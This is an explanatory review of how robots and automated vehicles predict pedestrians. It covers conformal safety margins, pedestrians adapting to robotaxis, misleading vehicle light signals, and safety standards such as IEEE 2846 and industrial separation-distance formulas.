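| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adjusted set | Highway, full set | Highway, adjusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the response model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, does not respond | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

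No interaction in the table ended in a collision. With drivers who responded as expected, the monitor intervened much less often, and with distracted drivers it became almost as cautious as the full version. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, the robot car always relied on the response model and collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of the roundabout interactions.

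They also tested a version that estimated confidence but assumed drivers ignore the robot car. This version treated cooperation as a sign that the model was wrong, so it overrode the planner about as often as the full version did, even when the driver was making room. The original confidence method has the same weakness.

The simulated distracted driver held her controls steady throughout, so the software had consistent evidence that she wasn't responding. A driver who starts to make room and then looks down at her phone would be a harder case. While trust is high, the small unsafe set lets the car enter situations that the full set would rule out. If trust then falls, the car may already be inside the full set, with no guaranteed way out.

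Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 interactions between cars in recorded traffic. The adjusted set was smaller than the full set and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe, though real drivers still often entered situations it would have ruled out. Because the recorded drivers couldn't react to the monitor, the replay tested how cautious the monitor was but not what would have happened if it had intervened.

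### Simulating people's responses to each plan

Another approach is to generate new error data for every plan. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, do this while the robot is moving:

1. A neural network predicts where each person will go, and the planner finds a path as if the forecasts were exact.
2. A simulator moves virtual people around the robot as it follows that path.
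3. The software measures how far the network's forecasts are from the simulated movements and calculates a conformal safety radius for each moment.
4. The planner finds a new path with those radii, and the software repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times or until the path and radii stop changing.

The radius still depends on a model of human behavior. It now depends on how the simulator's virtual people respond, instead of on recordings of people walking without a robot. The virtual people follow the ORCA avoidance rule, which could make them more accommodating than the real people in the tower-building experiment.

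Huang and colleagues ran 100 simulated test cases with 10 people, in which the robot replanned every 1.25 seconds. With three rounds of simulation, the regions contained people's movements 93 percent of the time on average, compared with 85 percent for a radius calculated in advance from crowds without a robot. An adaptive method that adjusted its radius after each miss reached 89 or 91 percent, depending on the version. The robot arrived slightly sooner with the new method than with the fixed radius, in 11.1 seconds rather than 11.4.

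Better coverage did not lead to fewer failures. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 cases with the new method and 99 with the fixed radius. When it replanned every quarter of a second, the figures were 97 and 100. These differences are too small to show that either method is safer. Even the fixed radius exceeded the researchers' 75 percent minimum for coverage.

Their safety theorem also says nothing about this test. It applies only if the repeated planning converges, and it guarantees a probability of avoiding everyone of at least

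1 − α*NT*,

where α is the failure rate for one person at one moment, *N* the number of people and *T* the number of moments. With α at 0.05, 10 people and 5 moments, this is −1.5, which any robot satisfies. To guarantee 90 percent, α would have to be 0.002.

The virtual people in the test also followed ORCA, so the simulator modeled them almost perfectly. One round of simulation gave the same coverage as ten, which Huang and colleagues attribute to this match. They expect to need more rounds with real people, and leave real-world trials for future work. But extra rounds only bring the plan into agreement with the simulator. If real people respond differently, the software can settle on a plan and radius that are consistent with each other but both wrong.

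### Adding a margin for the change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measure how people respond to the current policy and add a margin for how much the next policy could change those responses. The car starts with a large safety radius and makes many runs under the same policy. The software then uses conformal prediction to find an error bound that holds in a chosen share of those runs. It needs the margin because it must choose the next radius before anyone has seen how people react to the new policy.

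The size of the margin depends on two limits: how much the car's controls can change per meter of change in the radius, and how far a person's path can shift per unit of change in the controls. Their product is the gain κ. At κ = 0.25, changing the radius by 1 meter can shift a person's path by at most 25 centimeters.

If *r* is the current radius and *q* the measured error, the next radius has to satisfy

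*r*ₙₑₓₜ = *q* + κ|*r*ₙₑₓₜ − *r*|.

The new radius appears on both sides because the margin depends on how much the radius changes. When the measured error is smaller than the current radius, the solution is

*r*ₙₑₓₜ = (*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ).

With a radius of 2.0 meters, a measured error of 0.8 meters and a gain of 0.25, this gives

(0.8 + 0.25 × 2.0) / 1.25 = 1.04 meters.

The radius shrinks by 0.96 meters, which could move people by up to 0.24 meters. Adding that to 0.8 meters gives 1.04 meters. If the engineers had cut the radius straight to 0.8 meters, the larger change could have moved people by 0.3 meters and produced errors of up to 1.1 meters, well outside that radius.

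The car then makes another set of runs at 1.04 meters. If the measured error is now 0.9 meters because people react more strongly, the next radius is 0.93 meters. If the error is 1.2 meters, the radius must grow to 1.25 meters, slightly more than the error, because a larger radius can change people's behavior too. The formulas work only if κ is below 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one third.

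### The car and the pedestrian who moves away

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a car passing a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs for each update and a target of 90 percent coverage. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 meters per second and moved away from the car as it came near. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. With the margin included, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 meters, coverage stayed at the target, and the car's route became more efficient.

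Without the margin, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius stabilized. Two other methods kept using old error data, one from the first round and the other from runs without interaction. Their radius stayed at about 0.54 meters, and their coverage also fell to near zero.

Near-zero coverage means that the pedestrian almost always left the predicted region at some point during the run. It does not mean that the car almost always hit her, because she was moving away from the car and could leave the region while getting out of danger. The same modeling error would be much more dangerous on a street where people hurried across in front of the car.

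Coverage also fell so far partly because the simulated pedestrians were so alike. They all reacted to the car in the same way, and random variation spread their positions by a standard deviation of only about 11 centimeters in each direction over the 5-second run, so a radius 24 centimeters too small missed nearly all of them. Real people vary much more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly.

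In a second simulation, where one quadcopter flew among five others, the new method was no safer than the rest. All four methods avoided every collision, including those without the margin. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training, so they changed their behavior little when the first one changed its policy. The new method did let the first quadcopter fly with a smaller radius, about 1.0 meter compared with 1.3 for the two methods with a fixed radius. The radius shrank and settled, but the convergence proof did not cover this test because the gain was set at 0.6.

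### Can people's reactions be bounded?

The guarantee requires that a small change in the car's movements never causes a large change in a person's path. A decision to cross can easily violate this. Suppose a woman crosses if the car is at least 5 seconds away and otherwise waits. A car 69 meters away at 50 km/h is 4.97 seconds away, so she waits. At 49 km/h it is 5.07 seconds away, so she crosses, and three seconds later she is 4.2 meters from where she would have been had she waited. An even smaller difference in speed could have the same effect, so no fixed gain bounds her response.

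Perdomo and colleagues need a weaker condition, which concerns the population as a whole. If slowing by 1 km/h makes 2 in 100 people cross instead of wait, people's positions change by only 8.4 centimeters on average. But the proof by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limits how far each person's path can change, and anyone who switches from waiting to crossing exceeds that limit. Adding 8.4 centimeters to the radius would not protect that person. It would make more sense to allow for the share of people who might switch, as in the methods from the previous section that assume a certain amount of distribution shift.

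The limit on people's reactions is also hard to calculate. A worst-case formula gives a limit that grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that it can be far too cautious even for plans of moderate length. They suggest estimating the limit by trying several radii and measuring how much people's paths change. These tests can miss a sudden switch that occurs between two tested radii.

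They also assume that the first policy is already safe, and suggest starting with a radius large enough for any policy the car might use. But someone who can move at 2 meters per second could be 10 meters away after 5 seconds, even if the forecast was that she would stand still. A radius that large may leave the car no path at all, which brings back the freezing robot problem. A smaller starting radius needs separate evidence that it is safe, which the method can't provide.

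The amount of data needed is another obstacle. To be 95 percent sure of covering 90 percent of encounters, the software uses the 939th smallest of 1,000 errors. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the same formula would need about 1.5 million runs before each update. The car also has to follow a route fixed in advance on every run, whereas a real car would keep replanning as the person moved.

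Both this method and performative prediction assume that the same policy always produces the same distribution of human behavior. This assumption may be reasonable for people who have never encountered such a car, but people who pass one every day can learn what it will do.

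## How do people change once they have learned how the agent behaves?

People who encounter robotaxis every day may learn that the cars nearly always stop, and start crossing where they once would have waited. A lasting change in how people act after learning how an agent behaves is called *behavioral adaptation*. Unlike a reaction within one encounter, it carries over to the next car.

### The crossing game

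*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze who gives way at a crosswalk. It models the encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. An earlier summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), notes that pedestrians today usually give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car removes that doubt about the driver. In the model, the pedestrian waits for a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*.

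Suppose that crossing at once saves a woman 1 unit of time and trouble, a collision costs her 10,000 units, and *q* is the chance that the car fails to stop if she steps out. Crossing is worthwhile when

10,000*q* < 1, that is, when *q* < 0.0001.

If a pedestrian rates the harm of being hit at 10,000, crossing in front of a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times has an expected harm of 10, so she waits. The expected harm falls to 0.1 with a robotaxi that fails once in 100,000 times, so she crosses.

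That hundredfold drop is an assumption, and smaller drops can change the answer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. It found 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025). The insurance institute's study found 68 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. The table applies both reductions to *q*.

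| Chance that the car fails to stop | Expected cost of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (human driver) | 10 | Wait |
| 0.00032 (68 percent lower) | 3.2 | Wait |
| 0.00008 (92 percent lower) | 0.8 | Cross |
| 0.00001 (99 percent lower) | 0.1 | Cross |

With these costs, the choice switches at a reduction of 90 percent, which lies between the two measured figures. Neither figure measures *q* alone, because crashes per mile also depend on how often people step out.

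The pedestrian also acts on what she believes about *q*, which she can't estimate well from her own experience. A car that failed to stop once in 1,000 times would still have a 90 percent chance of stopping 100 times in a row, so after 100 safe crossings she can hardly tell whether the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Millard-Ball adds that the car needs enough distance to brake. If she steps out 10 meters in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, it will hit her no matter how good its software is.

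People do learn local driving habits, though. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* cites the example of Rome, where residents calmly cross through traffic that makes tourists hesitate or dash.

### Why an older model still predicts waiting

A predictor trained on encounters with human drivers typically uses the woman's position and movement and the car's distance and speed. These can all stay the same after she learns that robotaxis stop. Her belief about the car isn't an input, so the software still predicts that she will wait.

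The noisily rational model described earlier can show the size of the error. Let waiting score 0 and crossing score 1 − 10,000*q*, and set β at 0.5. With human drivers, crossing scores −9 and has a probability of 1.1 percent. After the pedestrian learns that the robotaxi almost always stops, crossing scores 0.9 and its probability rises to 61 percent. If the software still uses the old score, lowering β can't correct the forecast, because even at β = 0 the probability of crossing is only 50 percent. The model was reasonable when engineers fitted it, but it is now misspecified because the pedestrian has learned how the robotaxi behaves.

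The danger is that the car keeps its speed because its software predicts that the pedestrian will wait, while she steps out because she now expects it to stop. The chance that it fails to stop may then be much higher than she assumed when she decided to cross.

People can cross more boldly without more injuries if vehicles fail to stop for them less often. Suppose 1 in 100 people at the curb used to step in front of human drivers, who failed to stop once in 1,000 times. That makes 10 collisions per million people at the curb. If automated vehicles failed to stop only once in 100,000 times, the number would still be 10 even if everyone stepped out. With the 92 percent reduction applied to the human failure rate, it would exceed 10 once more than one in eight people stepped out.

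### Does trust lead to riskier crossing?

*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied pedestrians in a commercial robotaxi zone in China. For 20 minutes, 33 people crossed back and forth over a 15-meter zebra crossing with no traffic light. The traffic included ordinary vehicles and robotaxis, one of which the company Pony AI supplied for the experiment. Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles before and after.

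Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly, but their results table does not directly test the average rise. The before-and-after term is not significant by itself (*p* = 0.2). However, it estimates the change for someone who scores zero on a questionnaire about interacting with automated vehicles, and the lowest possible score is 1. The link between this score and trust was significantly stronger after the crossings than before. Each extra point went with 0.69 more trust beforehand and 0.82 more afterward. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the crossings, along with the second trust rating, which could partly explain the stronger link. The study also had no comparison group that crossed among human drivers only.

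People who described themselves as error-prone pedestrians trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that their trust grew because the cars always responded safely to their mistakes. That would be worrying, because the most careless pedestrians would get the most encouragement. But in the final statistical model, their trust didn't rise faster than other people's, so the crossings in the experiment probably don't explain the difference.

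None of this shows that anyone crossed more dangerously. A drone filmed the crossings, but the paper analyzes only the questionnaires. Participants were also told to cross as often as they could, so the film would not show how they cross by choice.

Other studies show how much attitudes and behavior can differ. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes an Australian online survey in which 493 people said they intended to take more risks when crossing in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. It also describes a virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues in Versailles, in which 60 people hesitated in front of automated vehicles and took longer to cross. Yet the same people tended to accept shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far lane. This could be dangerous, because the other driver may not stop when the automated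 car does. *eHMI*, a review of displays that tell pedestrians what a vehicle will do, describes people on a Dutch campus who felt safe near automated shuttles but did not trust crossing in front of them where there was no marked crossing.

### Evidence from cities with robotaxis

Robotaxis have been common enough in several American cities for residents to learn how they behave. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix have begun taking advantage of them. Its main example, a man who strolls against the signal in front of a Waymo, is hypothetical, and the article gives no counts.

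Waymo's cars don't always behave as the crossing game assumes, either. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes more of the test by Fowler, the Washington Post journalist who waited for Waymos in San Francisco. Fowler tried to cross more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten. Putting one foot out only sometimes made them stop, but darting into the street did. If the cars usually behave this way, people learn from them that waiting politely rarely works and that darting out does.

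Safety statistics can't show whether people have learned that the cars will stop for them. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) explains that the insurance institute's study of Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin counted only crashes that police would normally respond to. If people stepped out twice as often and the cars stopped every time, that count would not change. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A close call may happen because a pedestrian took a risk or because the car drove dangerously.

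A better test would be to film the same crossings for months and record the shortest gap that people accept in front of robotaxis and in front of other cars. If people are adapting, the gaps in front of robotaxis should shrink as the fleet grows, while the others stay about the same. None of these studies and reports includes this comparison, so the prediction that people will exploit robotaxis on a large scale remains plausible, but there is no good evidence for or against it.

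### A light that people learned to rely on

People can also learn to rely on a signal instead of watching the car. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested this in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds (*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, 2020). Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each faced 50 approaches by a virtual car travelling at 48 km/h. The car had a bright band of lights that came on when it was going to yield.

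In 18 of the first 36 trials, the light came on and the car yielded. In the other 18, the light stayed off, and the car yielded six times and drove past 12 times. On trial 37, the light came on but the car kept going at full speed. Twelve normal trials followed, then a second failure on trial 50. The light normally came on one second before the car began braking for one group, and one second after for the other.

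| People on the road as the car passed | Light before braking (28 people) | Light after braking (25 people) | Total (53 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, trial 37 | 10 | 9 | 19 (36%) |
| Second failure, trial 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 (9%) |

The figures in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* leave out seven people who had often walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding, behavior the researchers considered unrealistic. In the 12 earlier trials with the light off, only four of the remaining 53 people had been on the road when a car drove past.

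The light came on when the car was 38 meters and about 2.8 seconds away from the participant. Crossing the 4.19-meter road takes 3 seconds at 1.4 meters per second, so even someone who set off from its edge at once would not have reached the other side in time. Not all of the 19 were in the car's path. The car was 1.9 meters wide, so it left about 1.1 meters on each side if it was in the middle of the road. Kaleefathullah and colleagues say the car hit some people who had walked more than a meter onto the road, but they don't say how many.

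Participants had read beforehand that the light meant the car was yielding, so their reliance on it did not come from experience alone. They entered the road sooner as the trials went on, which suggests that experience strengthened this reliance. After the first failure, the group with the early light waited longer before stepping out, perhaps to check that the car was slowing down. This may be why none of them were on the road at the second failure.

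A real light could mislead someone even when it works correctly. If a car signals that it is yielding to a person farther down the road, a woman nearby may think the signal is for her and step out. A predictor trained on cars without such lights would be unlikely to predict this.

### Children who blocked a robot

In 2015, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues reported that children in an Osaka shopping complex had repeatedly obstructed a robot called Robovie 2. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its way to move, and if that failed, it went in the opposite direction. Groups of children without adults nearby blocked it on purpose, and some went on to hit and kick it.

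The researchers built a statistical model of this behavior and used it to plan the robot's escape. The software estimated the probability of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were around, and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 meters. If the risk was high, the robot headed for a more crowded place or a taller person. Height is a crude way to identify children because many wheelchair users also sit below 1.4 meters. A robot that avoids them would serve them badly.

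Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot's escaping reduced the abuse but interrupted its work. If the robot's job were to keep people away from a hazard, running away would leave them unprotected.

The children's motives also don't fit the crossing game. In interviews after the Osaka study, 74 percent described the robot as human-like, and half believed their behavior was stressful or painful for it. Nishiwaki and colleagues list curiosity, enjoyment and peer pressure as the reasons children most often give for abusing robots. A child who blocks a robot to see what it will do isn't trying to save time or get anywhere, so a model that assigns each person a destination will probably mispredict the child's movements.

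*Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* found that serious abuse develops in four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. It derived the stages from nine children, then tested what drives the escalation using 12 hours of data on 522 children. Nishiwaki and colleagues therefore tried to stop a single child's obstruction before others joined in. They programmed a robot to act angrier the longer a child blocked it, starting after about half a minute. In a laboratory test, loud, "furious" anger reduced how often children obstructed the robot, but quiet anger and scolding did not. A laboratory test can't show whether anger would still work after children had learned that it has no consequences.

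### A robot that estimates what people expect of it

*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a human model that changes as a person gets used to a robot. The name stands for adaptive theory of mind, after the ability to infer what others think and intend. The model represents the person as someone who predicts the robot's movements and plans around them.

The software describes both the person and the robot by two values, a top speed and a preferred distance from others. These represent what the person believes, so they need not match how the robot's planner really works. The software repeats three steps:

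1. It solves a game in which each party moves toward a goal while avoiding the other and any obstacles. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of paths from which neither party would gain by changing only its own. One path is the forecast for the person, and the other is what the person expects the robot to do.
2. The robot plans around the forecast and carries out its first action, while its sensors record what the person does.
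3. A version of the Kalman filter compares both predicted movements with the real ones and adjusts the speeds and distances.

For example, software that estimates a woman will stay 1 meter from the robot lowers that estimate if she passes at 0.8 meters. If she keeps passing at that distance and each meeting halves the error, the estimate is 0.825 meters after three meetings. Because the correction is gradual, the estimate would still be wrong at first if her behavior changed suddenly.

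Liao and colleagues first tested this on simulated people. In the main test, a robot and a simulated person had to pass through a narrow doorway 15 times. The researchers scripted the person to be conservative at first, then cooperative and finally aggressive. When the robot made its forecasts with a social-force model, it came within half a meter of the person, which counted as a collision, in 7 of the 15 rounds. The collisions happened when the person moved fast or meant to go first. With AToM, the robot waited when it needed to and reached its goal sooner.

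The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning. In one collision, the social-force model predicted that the person would walk straight toward the wall and turn sharply beside it, so the robot went first. This mistake about how people walk through doorways could have happened at the first meeting. A version of AToM that didn't update its values would have been a better comparison. In two other simulated scenarios, the researchers changed people's speed and preferred distance from round to round, the same two values that AToM estimates. Real people may also change in ways that AToM doesn't represent.

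Ten people then walked through a real doorway with a robot, 20 times each. One person always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot became quicker while a person's behavior was consistent. There were no collisions in the 200 rounds, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 1.5 percent. The study also reports no comparison with another predictor.

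AToM suits a workplace where a robot meets the same few people every day and their destinations are known. A car mostly meets strangers, and a few seconds of a pedestrian's movement won't show how many robotaxis she has encountered. The car's software could estimate how boldly people cross on average in a given neighborhood, but that estimate would be wrong for a visitor who has never seen a robotaxi.

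### What could discourage people from exploiting the cars?

One idea is to make yielding less predictable. For waiting to become the better choice again in the crossing game, a robotaxi would have to fail to stop for at least 1 in 10,000 of the people who step out. No operator could acceptably program a car to do that. A car could instead always stop for people in the road but yield unpredictably to those still at the curb. That would punish the people who wait, and Fowler's experience suggests that some would learn to dart out.

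Waymo's cars are already driving more assertively. WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that driving involves trade-offs, such as crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Waymo did not present this as a way to deter pedestrians. Assertive driving might keep traffic moving, but near people it leaves less room for mistakes. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 meters) of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 13 feet in about a third of a second, so a slightly later response can use up a margin of that size. Assertive driving cannot deter a toddler who falls, because she is not testing whether the car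 will yield.

Clearer signals could help people who don't know what a car will do. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* found that displays on the vehicle and signals built into the road both increased pedestrians' trust. But the Leeds experiment shows that a more trusted signal can do more harm when it is wrong. Turning the light on only after the car had begun braking did not solve the problem there. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people what the signals can and can't tell them, but young children are unlikely to learn this reliably. A signal that the car won't stop may not deter people, since two runners in Glasgow sped up despite the red lights.

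Enforcement would use fines, rather than the danger of a collision, to deter pedestrians. In the original example, crossing in front of a robotaxi leaves a pedestrian 0.9 units better off. If cameras caught 1 in 100 offenders, the fine would have to be at least 90 times what crossing saves. Changing Lanes argues against this approach because it would require facial recognition on a scale that the public would not accept, and because Virginia, California, Denver and New York City have decriminalized jaywalking since 2020. It recommends social disapproval instead, backed by alarms on the cars that draw attention to offenders. But it offers little evidence that such a norm is forming, and an alarm could embarrass someone who stepped out by mistake.

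Street design can separate people from cars or slow the cars down. Millard-Ball describes one future in which cities remove crosswalks and put up fences, and another in which they create more streets for pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of busy districts. Fences make walking less convenient, and people who climb over them may appear where the software predicts pedestrians are least likely. Low speeds are safer because pedestrians who trust a car to stop are more likely to be right. A car that can stop from 50 km/h in 14 meters needs about 2 meters from 20 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes.

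The drawback is slower travel. Scientific American describes another of Millard-Ball's scenarios, in which robotaxis become so slow that people go back to driving themselves, partly because pedestrians still give way to human drivers. Pedestrians would then lose much of the safety that let them cross more boldly. Slow streets would therefore work best where they apply to every car, automated or not.

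## How should an agent act when it cannot trust its predictions of people?

A woman is standing at the curb, 1.86 meters from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car's software has two models of her. Under the bus-stop model, she is waiting for a bus, and the probability that the car will hit her if it doesn't brake is 0.0001. Under the crossing model, she is about to step out, and the probability is 0.2. The software gives the bus-stop model a weight of 95 percent and the crossing model 5 percent. The braking threshold worked out earlier is about 0.001, assuming a collision counts as much as 1,000 needless stops.

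### Four rules for one pedestrian

The simplest rule is to trust the model with the most weight. Here that is the bus-stop model, and its probability is a tenth of the threshold, so the car drives on. If the crossing model is right, the car will hit one in five such people.

Another rule averages the models according to their weights:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.01.

This average is ten times the threshold, so the car brakes. Driving on has an expected loss equivalent to about 10 needless stops, compared with 0.99 for braking. About 99 percent of the average comes from the model with only 5 percent of the weight.

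A more cautious rule is to act on the highest risk that any plausible model predicts. Here that is the crossing model's 0.2, so the car brakes under this rule too. If the crossing model gave 0.01 instead, the average would be 0.0006 and the car would drive on under averaging, but it would still brake under the cautious rule. The outcome also depends on which models the designers count as plausible. If they ignore any model with less than 10 percent of the weight, the crossing model is excluded and the car drives on.

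Under the remaining rule, the agent uses predictions to choose an efficient speed and route, but only within a separate safety limit that doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the limit is based on the assumption that nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second. The woman then needs at least 0.93 seconds to reach the car's path. If the car can brake at 7 m/s² without delay, it only has to slow to 47 km/h to be able to stop for her, but if it takes half a second to start braking, it has to slow to 22 km/h.

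| Rule | What it relies on | What the car does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the best model | Probability of 0.0001 | Drives on | The crossing model is right |
| Average the models | Probability of 0.01 | Brakes | The weights are wrong |
| Guard against the worst plausible model | Probability of 0.2 | Brakes | An unrealistic model stays on the list |
| Predict beneath a safety limit | Top speed of 2 m/s | Slows to 22 km/h | She runs |

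Averaging the car's models gives the lowest expected loss if the weights and probabilities are right. The separate limit protects her even if they are wrong, as long as she moves no faster than the limit assumes. A car can use both by obeying the limit and averaging its models to decide whether to slow down further.

### How the same rules could stop the car for nearly everyone

The average exceeds the braking threshold whenever the crossing model has more than

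(0.001 − 0.0001) / (0.2 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0045

of the weight, or about half a percent. Designers often prevent a model's weight from falling to zero, so that the software can still respond if a person's behavior changes. If they set the minimum at 1 percent, the average never falls below 0.0021. The car then brakes for everyone at the curb to whom the crossing model applies, including people who really are waiting for a bus.

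Watching her longer lowers the average only slowly. Suppose the crossing model's 0.2 is the probability that she steps out within three seconds. Each three seconds in which she does not step out multiplies the odds in favor of that model by 0.8. Without a minimum weight, the average would take 12 such periods, or 36 seconds, to fall below the threshold.

Whether braking for everyone at the curb is worthwhile depends on how often people step out. If 50 in 1,000 people there fit the crossing model, driving on causes about 10 collisions, which count as 10,000 needless stops, while braking for everyone causes 990 needless stops. If all 1,000 are waiting for a bus, driving on causes 0.1 collisions on average, which counts as 100 needless stops, while braking causes 1,000.

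Engineers can therefore check the weights against experience. The two models together predict that about 1 in 100 people will get in the car's way. If nobody does in 3,000 similar encounters, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the crossing model should get much less weight. The encounters must come from similar streets and from a car that drives similarly, because people react to how it drives.

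A separate safety limit can also slow a car almost to a stop. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) simulated a car passing three parked recreational vehicles, any of which could hide a pedestrian. The speed limit was 30 km/h, and oncoming traffic left only 0.325 meters between the car and the parked vehicles.

| Assumption about hidden pedestrians | Average speed while passing | Total travel time |
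|---|---|---|
| None | 30 km/h | 16.8 s |
| They walk out at up to 1.6 m/s | 10 km/h | 29.1 s |
| Extreme values | 2 km/h | 76.0 s |

The middle row also assumes a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s². The extreme case combines people running at sprinters' speeds with slow reactions and black ice. Graubohm and colleagues stress that collisions are still possible even under the middle assumptions, because children can run much faster than 1.6 meters per second. More space beside the parked vehicles would allow higher speeds, but a narrow street may not have room for it. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't decide alone which collisions a car doesn't have to be able to avoid.

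### Fixed assumptions in road vehicle standards

Safety standards replace some of these judgments with stated assumptions about people. IEEE 2846, a standard for automated vehicles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers what other road users might reasonably do. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behavior as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." For each of several common traffic scenarios, the standard lists the kinds of movement that a safety model must limit. For a pedestrian crossing the road, one of these limits is

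*v*(*t*) ≤ *v*ₘₐₓ,

where *v* is her speed. Others concern how quickly she can change direction and how long she takes to respond.

The standard leaves the value of *v*ₘₐₓ to developers. Published maximum speeds in the overview include 1.8 meters per second for walking, 4.0 for jogging and 12.4 for running. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes its limits from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing in front of a car away from a crosswalk, the highest pedestrian speed was 8.24 meters per second.

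The assumed limit on people's speed greatly affects how the car can drive. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s² and no delay, people must be at least 1.6 meters from the car's path if the limit is 1.6 m/s. If the limit is 8.24 m/s, they must be at least 8.2 meters away, so the car would have to slow down for people on almost any sidewalk. A maximum taken from recordings is also unreliable, because a single tracking error can set it and a longer recording may contain someone faster.

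The standard does not cover errors in prediction and perception, and following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, according to *WG*, the page of the IEEE working group behind it. The standard would therefore not cover the Tempe car's misclassifications.

An amendment to the 2022 edition, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. A status report by IEEE (2026) lists it as published in May 2026, with a formal reissue due that summer. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), gives guidance on choosing values for a particular setting, updating them as a situation develops and checking the results.

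Test rules also contain assumptions about how people move. Graubohm and colleagues point out that the European Union's collision tests for fully automated vehicles use a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h, while even young children can run twice as fast. Passing such a test shows that a car can react to a pedestrian moving at the tested speed, but gives little evidence about how it would react to a child running into the road.

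### The protective separation distance

Standards for industrial robots give a specific speed. They permit several ways for a robot to work near people without a fence. One limits the force of any contact. Another, called speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before a worker can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain the formula for the *protective separation distance*, the distance at which the robot must begin to stop:

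*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

Here *S*ₕ is the distance the worker covers while the robot reacts and stops. *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and *S*ₛ is its stopping distance. *C* allows for how far part of the body can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in measuring the worker's and the robot's positions. With reaction time *T*ᵣ and stopping time *T*ₛ, the fixed value for the worker's movement is

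*S*ₕ = 1.6 × (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ).

Suppose a robot arm is moving toward a worker at 1 meter per second, takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It stops 0.4 seconds after it starts braking. The worker can cover 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 meters in the total time, while the arm covers 0.15 meters before braking and 0.20 while braking. With an allowance of 0.25 meters for *C* and the two measurement errors, the distance is

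0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 meters.

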